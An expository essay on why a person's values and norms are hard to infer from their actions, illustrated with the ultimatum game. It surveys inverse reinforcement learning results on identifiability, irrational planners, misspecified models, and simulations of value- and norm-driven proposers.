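# Inferring a person's values and norms from their actions, and reducing the ambiguity with counterfactual questions

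## Values, norms and the ultimatum game

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have all tried to infer people's values and norms from their actions, but a single action usually has several possible explanations. The ultimatum game, a bargaining experiment for two players, shows this difficulty in a simple setting. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. The other, the responder, can accept the split or reject it, and if they reject it, both players get nothing.

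Suppose a proposer has 100 euros to divide and offers the responder 50. The proposer may value fairness and think an equal split is right. She may care only about money and fear that the responder would reject a lower offer. She may have no strong view of her own and be doing what she believes people in her group do or expect of her. Or she may have made a mistake, such as misjudging the chance of a rejection or misreading the rules, and would have offered a different amount if she had thought it through.

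All four explanations fit the offer of 50 euros, but they don't all predict the same offer if the responder loses the right to refuse and the proposer learns that most people in her position keep 60. A proposer who values fairness still offers 50, one who feared a refusal offers next to nothing, and one who follows the norm offers 40. What a mistaken proposer does depends on the mistake. One who overrated the risk of refusal also offers next to nothing, so to distinguish her from one who judged the risk correctly, an observer has to leave the right to refuse in place and tell the proposer the true odds. One who misread the rules might offer any amount until someone explains them.

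A program that acts on her behalf needs the right explanation of her actions, because it will face situations in which nobody has observed her. For example, it might have to divide money with someone who cannot refuse. If it has mistaken her fear of refusal for fairness, it will give away half of the money she wanted to keep. If it has made the opposite mistake, it will leave the other person with nothing. A program that has mistaken a norm for a value will apply one group's custom in another group that does not share it. Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020) simulated such a program in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*. They describe an "ambiguity problem", in which more than one set of values and norms explains the observed actions equally well, and warn of serious ethical consequences when a machine uses the wrong set.

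### Values and norms

The 2020 simulation extends a model by Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, and both works take their definitions from philosophy and psychology. The philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Lambèr Royakkers define a value as what a person finds important in life, such as privacy, wealth or fairness. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, describes values as beliefs that are tied to feeling, refer to desirable goals and "transcend specific actions and situations". He uses this last feature to distinguish values from norms and attitudes. The European Social Survey (2023) gives the example of honesty, which can matter at work, in sport, in politics and among friends.

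Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values, including power, security and benevolence, which cover more specific values such as wealth and fairness. People rank these values differently. Mercuur and colleagues report his finding that people who respond positively to survey questions about wealth tend to respond negatively to those about fairness. Values influence conduct across many situations, but only weakly, so an observer who sees just a few actions may find little evidence of them.

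A norm is more concrete than a value. In general use, the word means what is standard, acceptable or permissible in a group. Mercuur and colleagues follow the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen in saying that a norm exists for a person when she perceives that other people do something or expect it, even if she is wrong about them. An observer who wants to know which norm influences her therefore has to know what she has seen of the group, and statistics about the group's actual behavior may mislead him.

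Mercuur and colleagues also require a norm to have four parts: whom it addresses; which action it concerns; whether it permits, obliges or forbids that action; and under what condition it holds. "Proposers should demand 60% of the pie in a one-shot ultimatum game" has all four (the pie is the sum to divide, and the demand is the share the proposer asks to keep). The condition ties the norm to a particular situation, whereas a value such as fairness has no such condition.

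A person's norms can therefore shift within an afternoon, as she sees more of how others behave, while her values stay the same. Mercuur and colleagues present it as a main insight of their simulations that values are the static component of behaviour and norms are the dynamic one. This result comes partly from their design, because they built value-driven agents that cannot learn. Assuming that values are fixed is reasonable over twenty rounds of a game, but less so over years.

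Norms often grow out of values. Delft Design for Values (2018) recounts Van de Poel's advice that engineers translate values into norms and norms into design requirements. But people also copy norms from one another without copying the values, so a person's norms and values can conflict. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of someone who works overtime because her colleagues do, against her own values. A proposer in the ultimatum game faces the same conflict if she thinks an equal division is right but has learned that everyone around her keeps 60. If she offers 45, she may be compromising between her value and the norm. But an observer could see the same offer from a proposer who has no inner conflict and likes money a little more than fairness.

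### How people play the game

The proposer divides a pie of size *p* into a share *x* for herself and a share *y* for the responder, so *x* + *y* = *p*. If the responder accepts, she receives *x* and he receives *y*. If he rejects, both receive zero. For players who care only about money, game theorists reason backwards from the last move. The responder accepts any positive *y* because it is more than he gets by rejecting. The proposer foresees this, so she offers the smallest positive amount.

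Even this prediction is not the game's only equilibrium. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, point out that every possible split can result from an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. If a responder has resolved to refuse anything under half, a proposer who wants only money does best to offer half, and the responder then never has to refuse. Theorists discard such equilibria because the threat is not credible, since a responder who wants only money would accept an actual offer of 10. Refusing a positive offer therefore contradicts the assumption that both players want only money, but an even split does not by itself.

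In *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) ran the first ultimatum game experiment, in which players divided sums of 4 to 10 German marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, 7 of 21 proposers offered exactly half, the most common choice, and the mean offer was 37% of the sum. One responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. A week later, when the players knew the game, the mean offer fell to 32%, only two proposers offered half, and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers.

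Hundreds of later experiments show much the same pattern. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. On average, proposers offered 40.4% of the pie and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. Average offers in individual studies ranged from 26% (21 participants in Peru) to 51% (11 in Japan). The stakes had little effect, with the predicted offer falling by less than six percentage points from the smallest pie in the data to the largest, measured against national income per head. Inexperienced players offered more than experienced ones. Regions of the world differed in what responders would accept, but not in what proposers offered. With one exception, cultural traits did not explain the differences.

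Acceptance falls steeply as offers shrink, which averages don't show. According to Güth and Kocher, responders almost always accept offers of 40 to 50%, and acceptance approaches zero quite quickly for offers below 20%. A few responders refuse offers of more than half. Behaviour also changes slightly with repetition. In the data that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use to tune their simulated players, proposers' average demand rises from 562 out of 1,000 in the first round to 584 in the tenth, and the acceptance rate rises from 81% to 87%.

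These regularities show that responders do not simply accept any offer that leaves them with more money. Someone who turns down 20 euros out of 100 from a stranger he will not meet again gives up money for the sake of fairness, for the satisfaction of punishing, or out of a habit that served him well in repeated dealings. Proposers' motives are harder to infer because the fair offer is close to the most profitable one. Güth and Kocher note that, given how often real responders refuse, proposers earn the most by offering either an even split or around 40%, and most offers fall in this range. Oosterbeek and colleagues describe the usual interpretation, which is that proposers act partly from a taste for fairness and partly because they anticipate refusal. The averages are compatible with this interpretation but do not show how much each motive contributes, least of all for a single person.

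Some evidence also supports the norm explanation. When Güth and Tietz auctioned the two roles in the 1980s instead of assigning them, hardly any proposers split the money evenly, and responders got about a third. The even split seems to belong to situations where the money is a windfall and neither player has a better claim to it, as we would expect if it were a conditional norm. But proposers had paid about twice as much for their role as responders had for theirs, so people may consider a two-to-one split fair once they count contributions. The experiment shows that an equal split is not a fixed goal for most proposers, but it doesn't show whether they follow a norm or a subtler idea of fairness.

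*On the Stochasticity of Ultimatum Games* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason not to treat mistakes as noise that averages out. In the study, 634 students played 200 rounds as proposers against a computer. They had little reason to be fair, because the computer could not receive money. The pie was 200 points and the possible offers were 50, 100, 150 and 200, which the computer accepted with probabilities of 44%, 55%, 70% and 100%. The best offer was therefore 50, a quarter of the pie, which earned 0.44 × 150 = 66 points on average, compared with 55 for an offer of 100 and 35 for an offer of 150. Yet students who saw these probabilities on the screen in every round offered about 37% of the pie on average, and students who had to discover them offered about 45%.

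Two further tests point to some of the causes. Students who failed a simple probability exercise offered more than those who passed it, and so did strongly risk-averse students. Only the failure with probabilities is strictly a mistake. Risk-averse players fear refusal, and will give up some expected money for a better chance of getting any. Qi and colleagues do not claim that fairness is irrelevant between human players, and their menu, with nothing below a quarter, differs from the usual game. But because players also made generous-looking offers to a machine, an observer should be cautious about inferring generosity from offers to people. The errors mostly push offers upwards, so they will not cancel out over many rounds.

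### Watching, intervening and asking

These cases lack what statisticians call identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if, under stated assumptions, enough data of a given kind would determine its value. Suppose someone says that two numbers add up to 10. Hearing this a thousand times would not help determine either number, but learning that they also differ by 4 would show that they are 7 and 3.

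Lack of identifiability is different from lack of data. If a proposer's offers vary between 45 and 55, an observer can estimate her average more precisely by watching more rounds, but he cannot learn why the average is 50 if every round takes place under the same conditions. Whether he can identify her concern for fairness depends on which situations he sees and what he is willing to assume about how she turns her concerns into offers.

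An observer who only watches cannot choose the situations people face. Sometimes these vary enough on their own, because some responders refuse and others accept, but several things tend to vary together. A proposer whose offer is refused learns both that low offers are risky and that people expect more from her. Fear of another refusal and the norm she has learned both give her a reason to raise her next offer, so the observer cannot tell which one led her to raise it.

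Experimenters intervene by deliberately changing the situation and observing what the proposer does. For example, they can remove the responder's right to refuse, replace the responder with a computer, or play the responder themselves and choose replies based on what they expect to learn. Because they chose what to change, they have a better idea of what caused any difference in the proposer's offer. However, intervening requires further rounds, and outside the laboratory they often can't change the situation.

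A counterfactual question imagines a change to one past event, which nobody can rerun, and keeps the rest of the history. Suppose the proposer demanded 60 in the third round and the responder accepted. What would she have demanded next if he had refused? An intervention instead adds a new event to the end of her history. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues can compute their simulated proposer's answer from its formula. A human proposer has to remember the third round and imagine it differently. Her answer is a report about herself, and no money depends on it.

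Both methods still require assumptions, and mistakes are again the difficult case. Suppose the proposer offers 50 to someone who cannot refuse. The observer will conclude that she values fairness, but only because he assumes that she understood the new rule. A colleague could maintain that she wants only money and made a second mistake. If nothing limits the mistakes he may attribute to her, he could say the same after every further experiment. Formal results on inferring goals from behaviour depend on this freedom to attribute mistakes.

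## What proofs say about inferring goals from behaviour

Most of these formal results come from inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores how good each outcome or action is, and a program searches for the behaviour that maximises the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to supply artificial agents with reward functions. A reward function is useful to such an agent because it carries over to new situations. For example, a program with a reward function that captures a driver's goals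 can work out what to do on an unfamiliar road, where a program that has only copied the driver's movements would have nothing to copy.

In the theory, a person's environment consists of the states she can be in, the actions she can take, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Her policy is the rule that gives her action in every state, including states she never reaches. In a repeated ultimatum game, the state is the history so far, the action is her next offer, and the responder's reply determines the next state.

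Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's basic theorem. A policy π is optimal for a reward function R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward in each state, and I is the identity matrix. P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between states under her policy and under action a. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to a reward that comes one step later. In words, she could never expect more reward by departing from her policy for one step.

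An observer who knows the environment and the policy can therefore write down linear inequalities that R must satisfy, but these almost always have many solutions. If a proposer offers 50 when she could have offered 40 or 30, the observer learns that she expects at least as much reward from offering 50 as from either alternative, and infinitely many reward functions meet those two conditions. R = 0 is always a solution, because it makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell chose the reward function under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, with a preference for functions that are zero in most states. This convention selects an answer without adding evidence about the person.

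### Harmless ambiguity and missing situations

Amin and Singh distinguish the ambiguity that matters for predicting or serving one person from a kind that doesn't, which they call representational unidentifiability. Suppose four outcomes are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 to someone. Subtracting 1 from each number and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and a person with these values would act exactly like the first person in every possible environment, so no experiment can tell the two apart. An observer can therefore learn how large one difference in reward is relative to another, such as a gain in fairness relative to a gain in money, but cannot learn from behaviour alone whether one person cares more intensely than another. Amin and Singh put the person who wants nothing in the same category, since she may behave in any way.

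Experimental unidentifiability arises when the observer has seen the agent in too few situations. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent moves through a grid with walls and always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x has value to the agent, or perhaps another square, y, also has some value and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path to x allows. Both explanations predict the same movements in the original grid. When the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new route reveals that y has value. In another grid, the agent goes to y if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away, which gives the observer an idea of the squares' relative value.

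Similarly, the proposer may offer an even split out of either fairness or fear of refusal. But Amin and Singh's agent always behaves optimally, so its route in a new grid can only reflect its goals, while a person's offer in a new situation may also reflect a mistake.

### A planner for every reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that people behave optimally. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner takes any reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and errors. The observer sees only the policy π = p(R) and must work out how much of it comes from her goals and how much from the way she pursues them.

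The proofs assume that this observer knows the environment and her whole policy perfectly, so he can already predict every action and would learn nothing by watching longer. The policy covers states she never reaches, so he also knows what she would have offered next if a responder had refused in the third round instead of accepting. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use more rounds of play and counterfactual questions about her offers, which can at best give a real observer the knowledge this one already has.

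Even so, he can't rule out any reward function. For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner turns R into π, namely the one that ignores its input and always returns π. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

One might object that a planner built to ignore its input is contrived and that a sensible observer would prefer simpler explanations. Scientists routinely rely on this preference, known as Occam's razor. It is also the usual way around theorems of this type, which hold only when every hypothesis is given equal weight. Most of the paper therefore deals with simplicity, which the authors measure by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together.

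Their argument begins with a lower limit on the complexity of any planner and reward function that fit the policy. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, and this takes very little extra code. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.

Three absurd pairs of planner and reward come close to this limit, because a short program can build each from the policy. The first combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that always returns π. The second gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for anything else, and its planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so she counts as perfectly rational whatever she does. The third reverses both signs, so she gets −1 for everything she does and always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. All three fit her behaviour perfectly, but none would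 help a program act on her behalf.

The true pair is probably more complex. It has to specify how strong each of her biases is in each situation, for example that an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this last step and support it with examples, but they do not prove it. The argument also depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the true pair takes very little code. They assume a reasonable language, in which operations such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum take little code.

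Another rival pair doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of the true reward function and add a second reversal to the planner, the two cancel out and the behaviour stays the same. The new pair is almost exactly as simple as the true one, yet it attributes to the person the opposite of everything she wants. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann find that if running time is counted as well as program length, equally simple versions of the absurd pairs remain. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three absurd pairs, but one could get around this by combining two of them, using one in half the states and the other in the rest.

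Suppose a proposer in the ultimatum game has 100 euros and offers 50 whenever the responder can refuse and nothing when he can't. Most people would conclude she wants money and is good at getting it. The following pairs all fit her offers equally well.

| What she wants | How she turns it into offers |
|---|---|
| Money | Competently: she expects responders to refuse low offers |
| Fair splits | Competently if he can refuse; otherwise she gives in to temptation |
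| To make exactly the offers she makes | By always choosing what she likes best |
| To avoid exactly the offers she makes | By always choosing what she likes least |
| Nothing | By fixed habit |
| To lose money | By competently pursuing the opposite of what she wants |

Nobody would take the last four rows seriously, but nothing in her behaviour rules them out. Many people would take the second row seriously, because they believe that someone can value fairness and fail to live up to it.

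### What a wrong guess can cost

Choosing the wrong reward function would matter little if the resulting actions suited the person anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the cost as regret, the difference between the reward she could have had and the reward she gets:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R),

where V*(R) is the highest expected reward that any policy can achieve under R and V(π, R) is what the policy π achieves. They then borrow a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for programs that receive corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy a program follows on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits her behaviour gives it at least half of the worst regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

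The half comes from pairing each reward function with its opposite. Suppose a program divides 100 euros on the proposer's behalf and gives *y* euros to another person, who can't refuse. If the proposer wants to keep as much as possible, the program falls short of her best outcome by *y* euros. If she wants to give away as much as possible, it falls short by 100 − *y*. The two shortfalls add up to 100, so one of them must be at least 50. In general, a policy's regret under R and its regret under −R add up to the gap between the best and the worst that any policy could do under R, so one of the two regrets must be at least half that gap.

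This bound holds only if the observer assumes nothing about the planner and every reward function with values between −1 and 1 remains possible, including the opposite of each. It is a worst-case bound, so it doesn't measure how often a program would do badly. In this example, the bound no longer applies if the observer can rule out the proposer who wants to lose money, but he needs grounds other than her behaviour to do so.

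### Assumptions that people share

People nevertheless judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions they didn't learn by observation, because the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. These "normative assumptions", as they call them, are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour.

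Even weak assumptions of this kind can rule out many explanations. If the observer assumes that people don't systematically choose what they like least and that they usually want something beyond what they happen to do, he can cross out the last four rows of the table. If he also assumes that a proposer who passes a quiz on the rules has understood them, he can no longer explain an offer by saying that the proposer misunderstood the rules.

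It is harder to tell whether a proposer who gives nothing to a defenceless responder wants money, or values fairness and gives in to temptation. An economist who takes choices as evidence of preferences would say that she wants money, while the proposer may say that she let herself down. People's standards of rationality do not agree very closely either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. They also cite 1974 work by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices violate the standard theory of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even where people agree, they may share a mistake, so the assumptions they share need separate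 evidence.

Such evidence could come from inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only one unlikely holding could beat. Bob bets confidently, and Alice matches his bet. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the better cards. Her action is the same in both cases. If we could read her reasoning as we read a computer program, we would see whether she calculated from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she matched the bet because she expected to win or because she expected to lose. But we would need to know what each part of the program stands for, and nobody knows that for a human brain.

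Another source of evidence is behaviour in tasks where the observer already knows what people want. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning from such tasks how people turn goals into actions, then using the result where their goals are unknown. For example, students in Qi and colleagues' experiment made offers to a computer. If they wanted only points, the gap between their offers and the most profitable offer measures their errors, and we could allow for similar errors when proposers face other people. This also assumes that people make the same errors with a human responder as with a machine. The approach is hard to carry out, too. Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward function in separate steps in 2019 and ran into significant practical difficulties.

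### Choosing the situations

An observer who assumes that a person behaves optimally can learn a lot about her rewards by choosing the situations she faces. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can set up any environment on a fixed set of *d* states can find every reward to within ε, up to harmless rescaling, using a number of environments proportional to log(*d*/ε).

In their method, the experimenter first finds the best and worst states by giving the agent a choice between staying where it is and moving to another state. Many such pairs fit into one environment, so each new environment halves the number of candidates. Then, in each remaining state, he offers the agent a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. He improves the odds of the gamble if the agent prefers to stay and worsens them if it prefers to gamble, until it has no preference.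 If that happens when the gamble gives a 60% chance of the best state, the state the agent is in is worth 0.6 on a scale where the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1.

With 16 states, four environments are enough to find the best state and four more to find the worst. Another seven narrow the value of every remaining state to an interval smaller than one hundredth of the scale. That makes 15 environments in total, and doubling the number of states would add only two.

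In practice nobody can rearrange a person's world so freely, so Amin and Singh also study an experimenter who must choose from a fixed collection of environments. They suggest always picking the environment that would rule out the most remaining reward functions if the agent gave its least informative response. They prove that this rule needs more environments than the best possible plan by at most a logarithmic factor.

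They tested the rule in simulated mazes of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. When the program saw the agent's full policy in only one maze, even the best of more than a thousand set-ups misjudged some square by more than 5 points. After 25 mazes chosen by the rule, the largest error averaged 0.27. The better of two random procedures still had an error of 0.97 after 25 mazes, a level the rule had reached after 16. The random procedures also seemed to stop improving, perhaps because their mazes had become too similar to add new information. This suggests that we can learn more about values and norms from a few well-chosen situations than from many haphazard ones.

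But the agent in these mazes never made a mistake, and the program was built on that assumption. A human proposer who misjudges probabilities would also misjudge the gambles in the two-stage method, and the experimenter would record her error as a preference.

### When the observer knows the planner

An observer who doesn't believe in perfect rationality can assume a specific kind of imperfection instead. The usual choice is a planner that researchers call Boltzmann-rational. It takes every action some of the time, but takes better actions more often. The probability of an action *a* is

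exp(βQ(*a*)) / Σ exp(βQ(*a*′)),

where Q(*a*) is the total reward the person can expect after taking *a*, the sum runs over all the actions available to her, and β measures how reliably she picks the better ones.

A Boltzmann-rational person's errors reveal how strongly she prefers one option to another. Someone who always makes the best offer reveals only which offer she ranks first. If a Boltzmann-rational proposer offers 50 three times as often as 40, the formula gives βQ(50) − βQ(40) = ln 3, or about 1.1, so the observer learns how much better 50 is for her, in units that depend on β. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an observer who knows a Boltzmann-rational person's policy can work out how she ranks all possible policies in the environment where she was observed. The same is true of a related planner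 that pursues reward while keeping its behaviour as varied as it can. With a perfectly rational person, the observer can generally identify only the policies she considers best.

These guarantees don't extend to new environments. Suppose a proposer splitting 100 can offer either 20 or 50, and responders always accept 50 but refuse 20 half of the time. Anna cares only about money. An accepted offer of 20 is worth 80 to her and a refusal is worth nothing, so offering 20 is worth 40 to her on average. Beth also likes money, but guilt halves the value of an unfair gain, so an accepted offer of 20 is worth 40 to her. She thinks a mean offer deserves a refusal, so a refusal is worth 40 to her as well. Offering 20 is therefore worth an average of 40 to both of them. If the even split is worth 50 to both, they will make the same offers in the same proportions, however long they play. But if responders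 can no longer refuse, offering 20 is worth 80 to Anna and still 40 to Beth, so Anna will usually offer 20 and Beth will usually offer 50.

Skalse and Abate show that, for all the standard planners, a reward function that fits behaviour perfectly in one environment may lead to the wrong policy in another, even if the two environments differ in only one state. The distance between the inferred and the true reward function in the new environment can be 1, the greatest possible on their scale.

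Another ambiguity arises when decisions follow one another. Suppose we add some extra reward to each state a person can be in, and each time she acts, subtract in advance the extra reward she can expect in the next state. These changes cancel out over time, so her choices stay the same although her reward function looks different. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour can identify rewards only up to such adjustments, however much data the observer has, and attributes a version of the result to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002. The adjustments cancel only if we weigh the future exactly as the person does. A program that gives more weight to the future than she does could therefore choose badly with a reward function that explains all of her own choices.

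### When the observer has the wrong planner

No simple formula describes a human mind exactly, so an observer's model of the planner will always be somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate find that some errors are harmless. If a person really is Boltzmann-rational, misjudging her reliability β only rescales the inferred rewards. Even if she isn't, an observer who only wants to know which policies are best for her can safely use the Boltzmann formula, as long as she takes every action some of the time and the best actions most often.

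Other errors are serious, because an observer who is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future, or about how she thinks her actions lead to outcomes, can infer a reward function that is very far from the true one. Suppose a proposer in the ultimatum game offers 50 of 100 euros instead of 20, and the observer assumes she expects responders to accept 20 nine times out of ten. A proposer who wants only money would then expect 72 euros from the low offer, so the observer concludes that she must care about fairness. But if she expects responders to accept it only half of the time, her expected gain from the low offer is 40 euros, and money alone explains her choice. Economists such as Charles Manski know this as the problem of separating preferences from beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats the agent's beliefs about how the world works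 as only partly identifiable from behaviour, and examines which actions remain possible in a new situation given that uncertainty.

People's attitude to delay is another likely source of error. Most programs assume that each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion, but psychological evidence favours hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply at first and more slowly later. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the difference with a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising a step later gives −16, and the benefits a step after that give 30. A person who divides each reward by 1 plus the number of steps until it arrives values the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so she wants to buy the membership and exercise. Once she has bought it,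 exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she would rather go home.

What she does depends on how she deals with this change of heart. If she sticks to her plan, she buys the membership and exercises. If she doesn't see the change coming, she buys it but goes home. If she does see it coming, she never buys it. Her reward function is the same in all three cases, but an observer who assumed the standard form of discounting could easily conclude that she wanted different things in each. Skalse and Abate prove that, in almost any environment where decisions follow one another, an observer who knew such a person's behaviour and way of discounting perfectly would still face too much ambiguity to determine what she would do if she discounted differently. This problem doesn't affect a single round of the ultimatum game, where the payoff is immediate, but it could affect repeated play in which a proposer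 gives up money now to teach responders something.

Small errors in estimating a person's behaviour can matter too. Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper shows that, for any planner whose policy varies smoothly with the reward function, two almost identical policies can come from completely different reward functions. The clearest case is a person who is nearly indifferent. A proposer who very slightly prefers 50 to 40 will choose 50 just over half the time, and one with the opposite preference will choose it just under half the time. After a few unusual rounds, an observer could mistake one for the other. If he then acts as though the inferred preference were strong, he may do the opposite of what the proposer wants.

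These are all worst-case results, and the typical error may be much smaller. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 experiments in which Chan and colleagues tested many models of human irrationality. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. So a more accurate model of how people make mistakes is useful even if it is never perfect.

### Several environments and several people

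Observing Anna and Beth in two environments can often separate them when one environment can't. Researchers are trying to establish when this works. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids that contain the same kinds of squares in different layouts. A program that learns in the first grid finds a reward function that works in both, but a program that learns in the second is left with an ambiguity that unlimited feedback there can't remove, and it may fail when it moves to the first. The result depends on which differences between outcomes the agent's possible paths can produce. Similarly, an observer can't separate fairness from profit as motives by adding versions of the ultimatum game if the fairer offer is also the more profitable one in all of them.

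*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a more encouraging proof from 2022 for observers who only want to predict or choose actions in a new environment. They don't need to identify the reward function completely. It is enough to have observed environments whose transition probabilities are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others.

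Even if an observer could fully identify the proposer's reward function, he could not tell from it which part is a value and which part is a norm. To tell these apart, he has to vary what the proposer has seen the group do. If her reward for offering 50 falls when she learns that most proposers keep 60, at least part of that reward came from the norm.

Observing several people can also help. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) narrows down the possible reward functions by combining the behaviour of people who all perform a task imperfectly. This is useful when they share a goal, as drivers heading for the same exit do. But proposers in an ultimatum game may differ in the values that the observer wants to know, and combining their behaviour could produce an average that describes none of them.

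Inferring rewards is harder in a game because each player's best action depends on what the other does. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a player who responds to another player's policy. It can be impossible to recover the responding player's exact rewards from one fixed pair of policies, so the paper instead seeks a reward function that leads to approximately the same responses as the true one. Even this may be impossible to find if the observer sees only one pair. To infer a proposer's rewards, an observer may therefore need to see her play against responders who differ in what they accept.

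Noise in players' choices helps an observer infer their payoffs, as it does with single agents. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives conditions under which an observer can recover payoffs from two players who choose better actions more often than worse ones, each allowing for the other's errors. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) addresses the harder problem of inferring the payoffs and the players' degree of rationality together. This is much easier than the problem Armstrong and Mindermann pose, because the form of the planner is fixed in advance and only its reliability is unknown. Both papers deal with competitive games, and those in the 2026 paper are zero-sum, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. The ultimatum game is not zero-sum, because a refusal costs both players money, and much of what an observer would like to explain is a responder's willingness to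 accept that loss.

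## A simulated proposer driven by values and a norm

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues avoid the problem of the unknown planner by writing the planner themselves. Their proposer is a program that follows a formula in which two numbers determine the weights given to wealth, fairness and the norm. An observer who knows the formula only has to find these two numbers, so any ambiguity that remains can't come from a wrong theory of how the proposer makes decisions. How much we can learn about people from the simulation depends on how closely the formula matches human play. Mercuur and colleagues had tested simpler versions of the formula in 2019.

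### Four models of a player

The human data come from *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games* (Cooper and Dutcher, 2011), which pooled data from seven papers in which people played repeatedly with changing partners. Mercuur and colleagues used 5,950 demands and replies from this work and expressed the demands as shares of a pie of 1,000. In the 310 first-round games, the average demand was 562 (95% confidence interval 547 to 576) and the acceptance rate was 81% (76% to 85%). A model matched people if its average demand and acceptance rate fell within these intervals.

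People may bring habits from earlier bargaining into the laboratory. To imitate this, Mercuur and colleagues let 32 simulated players practise until their behaviour settled, then compared that behaviour with how people played in their first round. They tried four kinds of player.

The learning money-maximiser responds only to its earnings. It keeps a score for each of eleven shares of the pie, from nothing to everything in steps of 10%. In each round it picks a share with a probability proportional to its score, then adds the money it earned to that score. A proposer demands the share it picked, and a responder refuses any demand larger than the share it picked. At its best setting, the model's average demand was close to the human average, but its demands varied twice as much as people's and its responders refused 40% of them. Its proposers are moderate only because its responders refuse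 so often, so the model can't explain why human proposers are moderate when human responders accept four demands out of five.

The value-driven player weighs wealth against fairness and never learns. It matched the human averages for both demands and acceptance. The norm-driven player starts at random and tries to behave normally, judging what is normal from its partners' behaviour. It demanded slightly less than half of the pie, and its responders accepted half of the demands. With other starting points, its demands could reach the human level, but the acceptance rate always settled at 50% or 100%.

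| First round | Average demand | Standard deviation of demands | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 562 | 129 | 81% |
| Learning money-maximiser | 551 | 259 | 60% |
| Value-driven player | 561 | 104 | 82% |
| Norm-driven player | 494 | 178 | 50% |

The fourth model mixes value-driven and norm-driven players in one population. Its demands stayed realistic when up to half of the players followed norms, because the value-driven players set a sensible norm for the others to learn. Its acceptance rate was realistic only when very few players followed norms.

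The value-driven player's success is weaker evidence than it appears from the table. Mercuur and colleagues could adjust two numbers, the average and the spread of the players' values, and chose them to match the same two human averages they then used to judge the model. The other two players' failures are more informative, because none of the settings they tried brought the money-maximiser or the norm-driven player close to both averages at once.

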